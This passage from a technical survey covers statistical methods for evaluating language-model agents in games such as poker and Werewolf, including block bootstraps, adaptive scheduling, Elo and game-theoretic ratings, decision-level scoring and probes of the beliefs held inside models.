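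A block bootstrap allows for this dependence without having to estimate r:

1. Treat each episode as one block. With duplicate deals, put both plays of the same 100 deals in one block.
2. Draw blocks at random until there are as many as in the original data. The same block may come up more than once.
3. Calculate the win rate in this new sample.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

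A block bootstrap keeps the hands in each block together, so the variation between samples reflects their dependence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a block bootstrap over episodes for this reason. Resampling the two halves of a duplicate separately would discard the main advantage of duplicate play, because the bootstrap would no longer account for the luck that cancels between them.

The method needs many independent blocks. In the Game Arena poker tournament, each pair of models played 20,000 hands, which make 200 episodes, or a reasonable 100 duplicate blocks. A single session of 20,000 hands with continuous memory would be only one block, so the evaluator couldn't calculate an interval.

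### Fixed and adaptive schedules

In a fixed round-robin, every pair plays the same number of games. In Game Arena's poker tournament, ten models formed 45 pairs and played 900,000 hands in total. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient, because some matches are one-sided while closely matched models need more games.

The adaptive scheduler that Game Arena now uses first fits a rating to each model from all the wins and losses in one game. For each pair, it then calculates its confidence that the higher-rated model is really the stronger one:

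q = Φ(|d|/√V).

Here d is the difference between the two ratings and V is the estimated variance of that difference. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard errors into a probability. If d is 0.6 and √V is 0.3, the difference is two standard errors and q is 0.977.

Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of T games in each seating order. Above that, the target falls to (1 − x³)T, rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05. In poker, where T is 100 matches, the target is still 99 at q = 0.96, then falls to 78 at 0.98 and 48 at 0.99. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

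Plomecka and colleagues report that the ten-game suite needed 147,015 episodes under this system instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%. They also disclose that in the two team games, where each side has two players, the scheduler mistakenly counted every episode as four separate results. This overstated the certainty of the results, so the scheduler stopped some pairs too soon. The saving in the eight unaffected games was 61.9%, so the error hardly changes the overall figure. Even if the scheduler had saved nothing in the team games, the total saving would have been 53.3%.

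To check whether the savings made the rankings less accurate, the researchers replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 games and produced almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.997. It put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly across pairs. Spreading games evenly took 2.5 times as many games to match the scheduler. This is good evidence for chess, but the researchers did not repeat the check on any game with hidden information.

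The scheduler also checks the results every few minutes, which raises the same problem as checking an interval after every hand. Plomecka and colleagues so treat q as a guide for scheduling, not as an exact probability. In their simulations, 99.87% of the pairs with q above 0.95 were in the correct order, so repeated checking seems to do little harm when each model has one fixed strength.

Real opponents may not fit that assumption. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scheduler can rate A above C with high confidence after only a few games between them. That saves money, but it could hide a case where C beats A, like the cycles among the Exploding Kittens agents. A fixed round-robin would be more likely to reveal it. The scheduler is also designed only to establish which model is stronger, so it may leave a one-sided pair with too few hands for a precise BB/100. An evaluator who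 needs results for individual matchups can use the sample-size formula to set a minimum number of games for every pair and let the scheduler distribute the rest.

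## Turning match results into ratings

A tournament of 39 models can produce 741 pairwise results, too many to take in at a glance. A rating system condenses them into one number per model. The ratings are useful as long as they roughly reproduce the results.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ. The predicted probability that player i beats player j is

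γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with strength 3 should therefore beat a player with strength 1 in 75% of their games. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses the same model in points, with R = 400 log₁₀ γ. The prediction becomes

1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

A strength ratio of 3 corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and a lead of 400 points predicts a win rate of 91%. Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary and ratings from separate leaderboards aren't comparable.

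Elo's original method changes a player's rating after every game, from R to R + K(S − P), where S is the result (1, ½ or 0), P is the predicted score, and K is usually 16 or 32. A player with a 200-point lead has a predicted score of 0.76, so with K = 32 they lose 24 points for a loss and gain 8 for a win. Updating after every game suits people, whose skill changes over time. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve between tournaments, so evaluators usually fit all the results at once. They also add a small penalty or smoothing term, because a model that won every game would otherwise get an infinite rating.

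*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) shows that when every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings make each player's predicted total score equal its actual total. Two players with the same total therefore get the same rating, regardless of which opponents they beat.

### TrueSkill for larger tables

Bradley–Terry compares two players at a time. TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel introduced in 2006, works with the finishing order at a table of any size. It describes each player by an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. In each game, every player's performance is a random draw around their skill with a standard deviation of β, and the players finish in order of performance. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. After each game, μ rises for players who finished higher than expected and falls for those who finished lower.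 The predicted probability that player i finishes ahead of player j is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)).

With the usual β of 4.17, a player rated five points higher has a predicted 80% chance of winning if both players have a σ of 1, but only 65% if both still have the starting σ of 8.33.

An evaluator could instead split a four-player result into six pairwise results and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. But one lucky deal can affect all six, so treating them as independent overstates how certain the ratings are.

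### Circles and copies

All these systems assume that one skill number per player is enough to predict every matchup. For Elo, this means odds multiply. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times as often as it loses, or 90% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win rates only if this rule holds for every set of three players.

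Suppose instead that A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. Each player averages 50%, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. Circles like this occurred in the Exploding Kittens tournaments.

If an exact copy of B joins the pool, A wins 70%, 70% and 30% against its three opponents, so its average rises to 57%. C's average falls to 43%, while B and its copy stay at 50%. The fitted Elo ratings are 35 for A, 0 for both copies of B and −35 for C. No agent's skill has changed, but Elo now predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, although C wins 70% of those games. With ten copies of B in the pool, A would average 66%.

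Adding copies of a player can distort ratings even when the players don't beat each other in a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, Elo predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%.

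Of the eight Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues rated, three beat one another in a circle: two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and Zen.

| Match (win rate of the first player) | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
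| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the likely winner wrong in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues propose. It gives each player two extra numbers, x and y, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating difference, measured in log-odds. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. But extra numbers will improve the fit to almost any table, so an evaluator should check the predictions on games left out of the fit. Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies can still distort these ratings.

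### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, is designed to remove the effect of copies. It first converts each win rate p into log-odds, a = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and 0.85 for a win rate of 70%. These numbers become the payoffs of a new game, in which two coaches each choose a player from the table and may choose at random. An equilibrium of this game is a mix of players that no other choice beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one, p*. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against that mix:

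nᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼp*ⱼ, summed over all players j.

In the 70% circle, each player makes up a third of the mix and all three ratings are 0. If a copy of B is added to the pool, B and its copy split B's third and the ratings stay at 0.

The method's weakness is that a tiny change in the results can cause a large jump in a rating. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If A wins 49.9% of its games against C, the three form a cycle and are all rated 0. If A wins 50.1%, it beats both of the others, and the mix consists only of A. B's rating then drops to −1.5, its log-odds against A. No realistic number of games could distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%.

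Nash averaging can also leave out most of the pool. A bot that loses to everyone gets no weight, so the method can't measure how much agents earn from weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't let evaluators choose the weights, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

### Counting games as votes

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task, or each game, is a voter that ranks the agents taking part. The basic quantity is the margin between two agents x and y,

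δ(x, y) = (votes that put x above y) − (votes that put y above x).

Different voting rules turn these margins into a ranking:

- **Copeland** gives an agent one point for every opponent it leads and half a point for every tie.
- **Ranked Pairs** accepts the leads one by one, from the largest to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a circle.
- **Maximal lotteries** solves the same kind of game as Nash averaging, with margins as payoffs. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and solve the game again for the rest, so agents in a circle can come out as a tied group.

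Suppose A leads B by 40 games, B leads C by 20, and C leads A by 10. Ranked Pairs accepts the first two leads and skips the third, so it ranks them A, B, C. Adding copies of B doesn't change that order. The maximal lottery gives C a weight of 4/7, A 2/7 and B 1/7, although C has the narrowest lead of the three. The weights therefore shouldn't be read as measures of strength.

Not every voting rule withstands copies. The table returns to the 70% circle.

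| Method | A, B, C in the circle | A, B, C after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50%, 50%, 50% | 57%, 50%, 43% |
| Elo | 0, 0, 0 | 35, 0, −35 |
| Copeland | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1 |
| Nash averaging | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Lanctot and colleagues compare nine voting rules on three properties. First, if one agent beats every other, the rule should choose it. Second, adding copies of an agent should not change the result. Third, an agent that wins in two separate sets of votes should also win when they are combined. Only maximal lotteries has all three properties.

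Voting needs no common scale, so it can combine chips from poker with wins from Dark Hex, but within each vote a narrow victory counts as much as a large one. Margins, meaning wins minus losses, also depend on how many games a pair has played. An agent that wins all 10 games against an opponent has a margin of 10, while one that wins 110 of 200 has a margin of 20. If an adaptive scheduler has given one-sided pairs fewer games, the evaluator should convert the results to win rates before using a rule that depends on the size of the margins.

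### Evaluation as a three-player game

Researchers later extended Nash averaging to games with more than two players, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that one such extension no longer guarantees protection against copies. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, restore that protection in a game designed for leaderboards where models answer users' prompts. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The payoffs are:

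- The king gets u, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how much better its model's answer is than the rebel's.
- The rebel gets −u, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king.
- The prompt player gets |u|, so it gains by finding prompts that separate the models.

A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by always choosing that model instead of following the king's equilibrium strategy. At an exact equilibrium, the king can't gain by switching, so the highest possible rating is 0. To evaluate game-playing agents, one could replace the prompts with roles or opponents.

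Liu and colleagues also simulated developers building models to maximise their ratings. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common among the prompts, while under the equilibrium ratings they stayed varied. Because the simulated developers optimised only for ratings, the result shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength in practice.

Equilibria of three-player games are harder to compute than those of two-player zero-sum games, and different equilibria can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues therefore need a rule for choosing an equilibrium, which makes the result harder to explain. The payoffs are also a design choice. For example, the penalty for copying the king's model favours the king.

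### The case for Elo

Elo uses the result of every game, gives a win probability for every pair and is easy to compute. If the evaluator has removed copies from the pool and circles are rare, Elo's assumption may do little harm. In 2026, Lanctot and other researchers tested this in experiments on active evaluation, where an algorithm decides which agents to compare next. They measured how far each method's ranking was from a known correct one. According to Plomecka and colleagues, Elo was a reliable baseline, although Soft Condorcet Optimization did better on real data from Atari games.

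This is a good answer to the claim that Elo is useless, but it doesn't settle the argument about circles, because the test requires a correct ranking and the 70% circle has none.

Some apparent circles are also just noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no circles among eight models in their complete set of Werewolf games, but found about two per sample when they drew random samples of 1,000 games from it. An evaluator should therefore check that a circle is larger than sampling error before switching to a more complicated method.

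### Unequal roles in Werewolf

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two werewolves play against a village of six, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player from the werewolves. The two sides don't have equal chances. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of 500 games, helped by a simple plan in which the seer reveals itself and the doctor protects it every night. After the researchers stopped the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the speaking and voting order, the village's win rate fell to 56.7%.

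Even under these rules, a model that happens to play more games on the village side will look stronger than it is. This imbalance mostly evens out over thousands of games, but an overall rating still doesn't show when a model is good in one role and poor in another.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore adapted the method of Liu and colleagues. They calculated v(m, r), the win rate of model m in role r, from 31,472 games between February 2026's leading models. One player in the rating game chooses a role and the other two choose models, A and B. The payoffs are:

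- u_A = v(A, r) − v(B, r)
- u_B = −u_A
- u_role = |u_A|

If two models win 60% and 45% of their games as werewolves, but 58% and 57% as villagers, the role player gains 0.15 by choosing werewolf and only 0.01 with villager. Roles that separate the models therefore tend to get more weight. To keep noisy results from dominating, the researchers replaced the raw win rates with the probability that one model's true rate is higher than the other's. They then used the most evenly spread correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no player gains by deviating from its part.

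| Model | Game-theoretic rating | 95% interval | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 116 to 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
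| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | fixed |

The two methods produce the same order, as do Copeland and Ranked Pairs, but the gaps differ. The largest gap in the game-theoretic ratings is between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are only 14 Elo points apart. The largest gap in Elo is one place lower, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The ratings by role may explain this, because the latter two models both did poorly as the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

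The researchers also report that their game-theoretic method separates the best models more clearly than OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill, or a group version of Elo. In the figures above, it separates Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2 more clearly than ordinary Elo does, but Elo does better with the two Grok models, so the figures don't show a general advantage over ordinary Elo. The main benefit of the game-theoretic method here is its breakdown by role.

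Rating teams takes far more data than rating individuals. The researchers tried to rank all 28 pairs of models as teammates, but 48% of the possible comparisons never occurred in the 31,472 games, and the ranking was inconclusive.

### One leaderboard for ten games

The Unified Leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues fits a single Bradley–Terry strength per model across all ten games in the Game Arena suite, which doesn't include Werewolf. Each episode counts as one win, draw or loss, so a 100-hand poker match produces a single result, just as a game of chess does. Each episode of a game with N episodes has a weight of 1/N, which gives every game the same total weight. The data include 28,326 episodes of bargaining and 8,838 of chess, so one chess result counts 3.2 times as much as one bargaining result.

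The researchers calculate intervals by resampling the episodes 500 times, separately for each game, pair and seating order, and refitting the ratings each time. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points (95% interval 416 to 432), followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 (354 to 368) and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 (349 to 364). Only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking are clearly separated.

The ranking doesn't depend much on the method of combining games. Six alternatives, including average win rates and average ranks, each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs. But they all use the same pool and the same games, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold with a different pool or different games.

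The intervals don't account for changes in the pool of models. When 16 new models joined, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. The intervals around the two ratings don't overlap. The researchers had kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed, so a shift of the whole scale can't explain the drop.

A single number also hides large differences between games. GPT-5.6 Luna is 33rd of 39 overall, but seventh of 28 at poker and last in the Coin Game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart in an earlier version of the leaderboard, yet their direct games were often one-sided:

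| Game | Claude Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four board games other than chess | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Reasoning effort may explain part of this pattern. Claude Opus 5 used about two to three times as many reasoning tokens per turn in the four board games, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about twice as many in poker and bargaining.

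When a single rating can't fit a model's results in every game, that rating also depends on which opponents the model plays most. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back, drawing match outcomes from the models' ratings for each game. The simulated scheduler ended one-sided matchups sooner than the real one had. The top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, even though the simulation left their skill unchanged.

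### What to publish

Evaluators should publish the full pairwise table, with wins, draws, losses and the number of games for each pair, because readers can calculate any of these ratings from it. Poker results also need the average winnings per pair, and games with unequal roles need a separate table for each role.

Evaluators should report an uncertainty interval for every rating and for the difference between neighbours in the ranking. They should resample the differences directly instead of checking whether two intervals overlap, because the errors in ratings from the same fit are correlated. They should also list the players in the pool and explain how they fixed the zero point, since adding a player can change everyone else's rating.

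The ratings should come from at least two methods, including one that is unaffected by adding copies of an agent. Bradley–Terry and Ranked Pairs are a reasonable combination. If their rankings differ, the pairwise table will show which matchups are responsible.

Evaluators can use the same table to compare each pair's actual win rate with the rating system's prediction. In the circle with a copy of B, A is predicted to beat C in 60% of games but wins only 30%. Over 100 games the standard error is about 5 points, so luck can't explain the difference. Among 741 pairs, about 37 would fall outside a 95% margin by chance. If many more do, one number per player isn't enough to predict results in that pool.

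## Scoring single decisions and stated beliefs

A poker player can make a bad call and still win the pot. Ratings average out this luck over many hands, but they don't show which decisions were good. In a small game, evaluators can score each decision directly, because a computer can calculate the value of every action and the probability of every hidden card.

The most direct score is the value lost against a given opponent, which is the average result of the best action minus that of the chosen action. A second score compares the agent's action probabilities with those of an equilibrium policy. A third compares the agent's stated belief, the probabilities it reports for the hidden cards, with the correct posterior given by Bayes' rule after the opponent's actions.

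The last two scores need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, summed over all possibilities x.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Another measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite when one distribution rules out something that the other allows, which often happens with the beliefs that language models state.

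### One Kuhn decision, scored three ways

Suppose an agent in the second seat of Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. Over many repetitions, it calls 10% of the time. When asked which card the opponent holds, it gives the jack and the king a 50% chance each.

If an equilibrium opponent sometimes bluffs, it bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the correct posterior is 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. Calling earns 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1 on average, and folding also earns −1, so the agent loses no value by choosing either. The equilibrium policy calls one time in three. The distance between the agent's policy and the equilibrium policy is ½(|0.1 − 0.333| + |0.9 − 0.667|) = 0.233. The agent's belief error is ½(|0.5 − 0.25| + |0.5 − 0.75|) = 0.25.

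The always-bet bot bets with every card, so its bet gives no information about which card it holds, and the agent's 50–50 belief is correct. Calling now earns an average of 0 chips and folding earns −1, so an agent that folds 90% of the time loses an average of 0.9 chips per decision.

| Score | Equilibrium opponent | Always-bet bot |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost, in chips | 0 | 0.9 |
| Distance from the equilibrium policy | 0.233 | 0.233 |
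| Distance from the correct posterior | 0.25 | 0 |

An evaluator can also check whether the agent's action fits its stated belief. If the agent says both cards are equally likely, it should call, but it does so only 10% of the time. A coin toss would pick the right action half the time.

A policy's distance from equilibrium does not determine how much it loses. A second player who always folds the queen to a bet is 0.333 from the equilibrium policy but loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. One who calls with the jack 5% of the time is only 0.05 away but loses an extra chip on each of those calls.

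### PokerBench: comparing moves with a solver's answers

In full-size poker, the usual shortcut is to compare an agent's moves with a solver's. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collects 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em. It keeps situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time and counts that action as correct. It also balances the answers, because otherwise a player who folded every hand would be right almost 90% of the time.

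GPT-4 chose the correct type of action in 65.5% of situations. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 40.0%, but rose to 80.6% after training on 110,000 similar situations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The scores predicted which of two versions of the same model would win. Three versions saved during training, with scores of 61%, 70% and 81%, played 50,000 hands against each other. The higher-scoring version won every match, by 25 to 51 BB/100, a margin too large to be explained by chance.

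However, GPT-4 beat the fully trained Llama by 22 BB/100 despite its lower score. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's aggressive betting, which solvers rarely use and Llama had therefore seldom seen in training. That is plausible, but the match lasted only 1,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the margin of error is about 81 BB/100, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was better.

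A more basic problem is that the scoring method can rank an exploitable agent above an equilibrium player. In the Kuhn example, a solver folds the queen two times in three, so "fold" would be marked correct. An agent that always folds would then score 100%, and an exact equilibrium player only 67%. Folding and calling are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, but an agent that always folds is easier to exploit because its opponents can bluff more often. Accuracy also gives a small mistake the same weight as one that loses the whole stack.

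### Instrumenting Failure

Kingston and colleagues scored every decision, using games small enough to compute an almost exact equilibrium. They tested three open-weight models from 2024: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model played each of the five games against each of the four opponents described earlier, making 60 combinations. In the basic condition, the models had no memory of earlier hands and ran at temperature 0. They played ten runs of 1,000 hands per combination and made about 1.2 million decisions in total.

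The researchers scored eight properties:

| Property | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Invariance | How much the policy changes when the actions get new names |
| Adaptivity | Whether play gets closer to a best response over many hands |
| Randomisation | Value lost, compared with a random player |
| Payoff sensitivity | How much the policy changes when all payoffs are rescaled, which shouldn't matter |
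| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities are better calibrated than a uniform guess |
| Sequential rationality | Distance from the reference policy in situations that equilibrium play almost never reaches |
| Belief | Error in the stated belief, and how often the action is a best response to it |
| Value of information | How much the agent gains from moves that reveal hidden facts, in Dark Hex only |

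Some of these names overstate what the scores measure. The randomisation score, for example, measures value instead of mixing, because an agent at temperature 0 hardly mixes. Across 180 cases, including the runs with memory, the models did clearly better than a random player on this score in 100 and clearly worse in 39.

#### The belief question

After each action, the researchers used a separate call to ask the model what the opponent might be hiding. This call included the same state and memory as the call that produced the action, but not the action itself, so the model couldn't adjust its stated belief to justify its move. The researchers compared the answer with the posterior for an equilibrium opponent. They also worked out which actions would be best if the stated belief were true, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the hand.

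This differs from the Werewolf belief audit, in which a program supplied the beliefs, and from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, in which Lin, Dai and colleagues had a language model judge whether a player's written reasoning matched its action. They called the mismatch a "knowing–doing gap".

#### When to withhold a score

In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, which have no chance events, a model at temperature 0 may play the same game many times against a predictable opponent. Its belief score then depends on a few repeated answers, so it can look informative when it isn't.

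The researchers therefore withheld a score in any of these cases:

- There were fewer than 30 usable answers, or the program couldn't match them to a valid posterior.
- The model never saw two different prompts that it could have answered differently.
- The correct posterior changed between prompts, but the model gave the same action and the same belief every time.

The researchers kept every belief score from Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but withheld the scores from 19 of the 24 combinations in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. In 14 of the 19, the games had too little variety. In the other five, the model had failed to respond to changes it could see, which is a finding about the model. The researchers still printed the withheld values with the reason, so readers can check the decision.

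#### How good were the beliefs?

The table gives the average distances from the correct posterior. The frozen belief is a baseline that starts with the correct posterior at the player's first decision and never changes during the hand.

| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All decisions** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Uniform belief | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Frozen belief | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
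| **After the first decision of a hand** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| Uniform belief | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Frozen belief | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, the models did better than a uniform guess but worse than the frozen belief. Kingston and colleagues conclude that an agent that stated the odds from the deal and never updated them would have beaten all three models. That conclusion is too strong, because the frozen belief is correct by definition at every first decision. When the player sits second, the frozen belief also includes the correct inference from the opponent's opening move.

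On the later decisions, which are a fairer test, Qwen's stated beliefs were somewhat better than the frozen ones, and the other two models' were about as good as the frozen ones. So the models gained little or nothing from the evidence that arrived during a hand.

The models' actions were only loosely related to their stated beliefs. The models put between 39% and 53% of their action probability on a best response to the stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In the combinations where the action usually responded to the state, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it. The figures for Mistral and OLMo come from only four combinations each.

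The models' actions also agreed about as well with the correct posterior as with their own stated beliefs. Qwen's agreement, for example, was 19 points above chance with the posterior and 18 points above chance with its stated beliefs. This gives little reason to think that the models consulted their reported beliefs when choosing actions.

#### Actions that never changed

Some models played the same action whatever they saw. OLMo's action in Kuhn poker, for example, depended on its seat and the legal actions but not on its card. To measure this, the researchers grouped decisions by seat and legal actions, then checked whether the model chose the same action for every prompt in a group.

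Of the 60 combinations, 14 had too little variety to tell whether the model's action varied with the state. In another 8, the equilibrium policy's most likely action never changed, so a constant action did not indicate a fault. In the remaining 38, the model's action never varied with the state in 10, varied in every group in 8, and varied in only some groups in 20.

A small change in temperature altered this picture:

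| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with enough variety | 46 | 50 |
| Action never varied | 16 | 5 |
| Action varied in every group | 8 | 21 |
| In between | 22 | 24 |

These counts include the combinations in which the equilibrium policy is also constant. At temperature 0.2, OLMo's action in Kuhn poker was no longer constant in any group. Part of this change may come from the measure itself, because a few random deviations can stop a group from counting as constant. The belief results barely changed, with average errors of 0.252 to 0.298.

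Whether a model's action varies depends on the prompt as well as the model and the temperature. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral's action in Kuhn poker never varied, while OLMo's usually did. With the final version, the reverse was true.

Memory also seemed to help at first. The researchers gave the models a summary of earlier hands, then a summary plus a transcript of recent ones. Constant play became less common in 9 of the 13 pairs of model and game where it could have fallen, but in only 4 pairs at temperature 0.2. The researchers did not test a prompt with irrelevant text of equal length, so any longer prompt might have the same effect.

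#### What the scores leave out

Kingston and colleagues used one equilibrium as the standard for every opponent, so their scores penalize deviations that exploit a weak opponent. Against the always-bet bot, an agent that always calls with the queen plays perfectly but is 0.667 from the equilibrium policy, and its correct 50–50 belief has an error of 0.25. Equally good actions can also be far from the equilibrium policy. In Kuhn poker, 80% of the models' actions were within 0.01 chips of the best available against the reference, compared with 56% in Liar's Dice.

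An evaluator who knows the opponent's policy can avoid the first problem by calculating the posterior and the best action against that opponent. This works for scripted, RL and solver bots because they can all output their action probabilities.

The prompt for the belief question told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent and explained how to update a belief in three steps, while the action prompt did neither. A model could therefore give sensible answers to both and still look inconsistent. The researchers plan to repeat the test with matching prompts. They make no claims about language models in general, but they also plan to test models of about 30 billion parameters, including reasoning models.

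Their most useful advice for other evaluators is to report a chance level beside every consistency score. OLMo's 39%, for example, is only three points above the 36% that random play would have scored.

### Beliefs inside the model

A stated belief may not reflect everything a model has worked out. Sobotka and colleagues compared what models say with what a simple program can read from their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

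- repeated two-player games with two actions, against an opponent with a fixed mixture of actions
- a larger Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and three betting rounds
- The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

The program, called a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers trained it on games where they knew the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and tested it on new games. They also asked the models in words about the same facts.

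The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on many games with known answers and the models were not. To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained an equally simple program on the facts stated in the prompt. It was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating an opponent's habits but near chance at finding an equilibrium, so the model must have done some of the equilibrium calculation itself.

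The beliefs also got worse as games went on. By round 10 of the repeated games, changes in the probed beliefs correlated less than half as strongly with the correct changes as they had at the start.

The models made poor use of this information. In the repeated games, choosing the best response to the probed belief would have raised the model's average payoff in about 95% of games. Some of these gains could be tiny, so the average gain is more informative. Llama achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probed belief would have given it 96% of the rest. Acting on its stated beliefs would also have helped, so inaccurate reports can't explain the whole problem.

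The researchers then changed the activations to push a model towards a particular belief. In the repeated games, this moved its actions in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In Kuhn poker, the figure for gpt-oss stayed near 50%. Either the models make little use of these beliefs, or the probe captures only part of what they use. Writing the probed beliefs into the prompt changed the models' actions more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

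In the repeated games, the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out a calculation first. The gap may be smaller in stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed with two actions but reopened with three. Researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so the probe comparison is possible only for open-weight ones.

### Estimating exploitability by querying every information set

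Scores for single decisions don't measure exploitability, because an opponent can exploit a pattern across many decisions. In a small game, an evaluator can measure the whole policy and then calculate a best response to it, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* did for neural networks in Liar's Dice. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exact exploitability by going through the whole game tree.

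For a language model, the steps could be:

1. Write the prompt for every information set, in both seats.
2. Sample the model's action about 100 times for each prompt. For an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first, read the probabilities of the legal actions directly.
3. Skip information sets that the model's own earlier actions rule out. If it always bets with the king in Kuhn poker, its play after passing with the king doesn't matter.
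4. Calculate the best response to the measured policy and subtract the value of the game.

This works only if the prompt describes the current hand alone. If the model also sees earlier hands, each different history creates a new information set.

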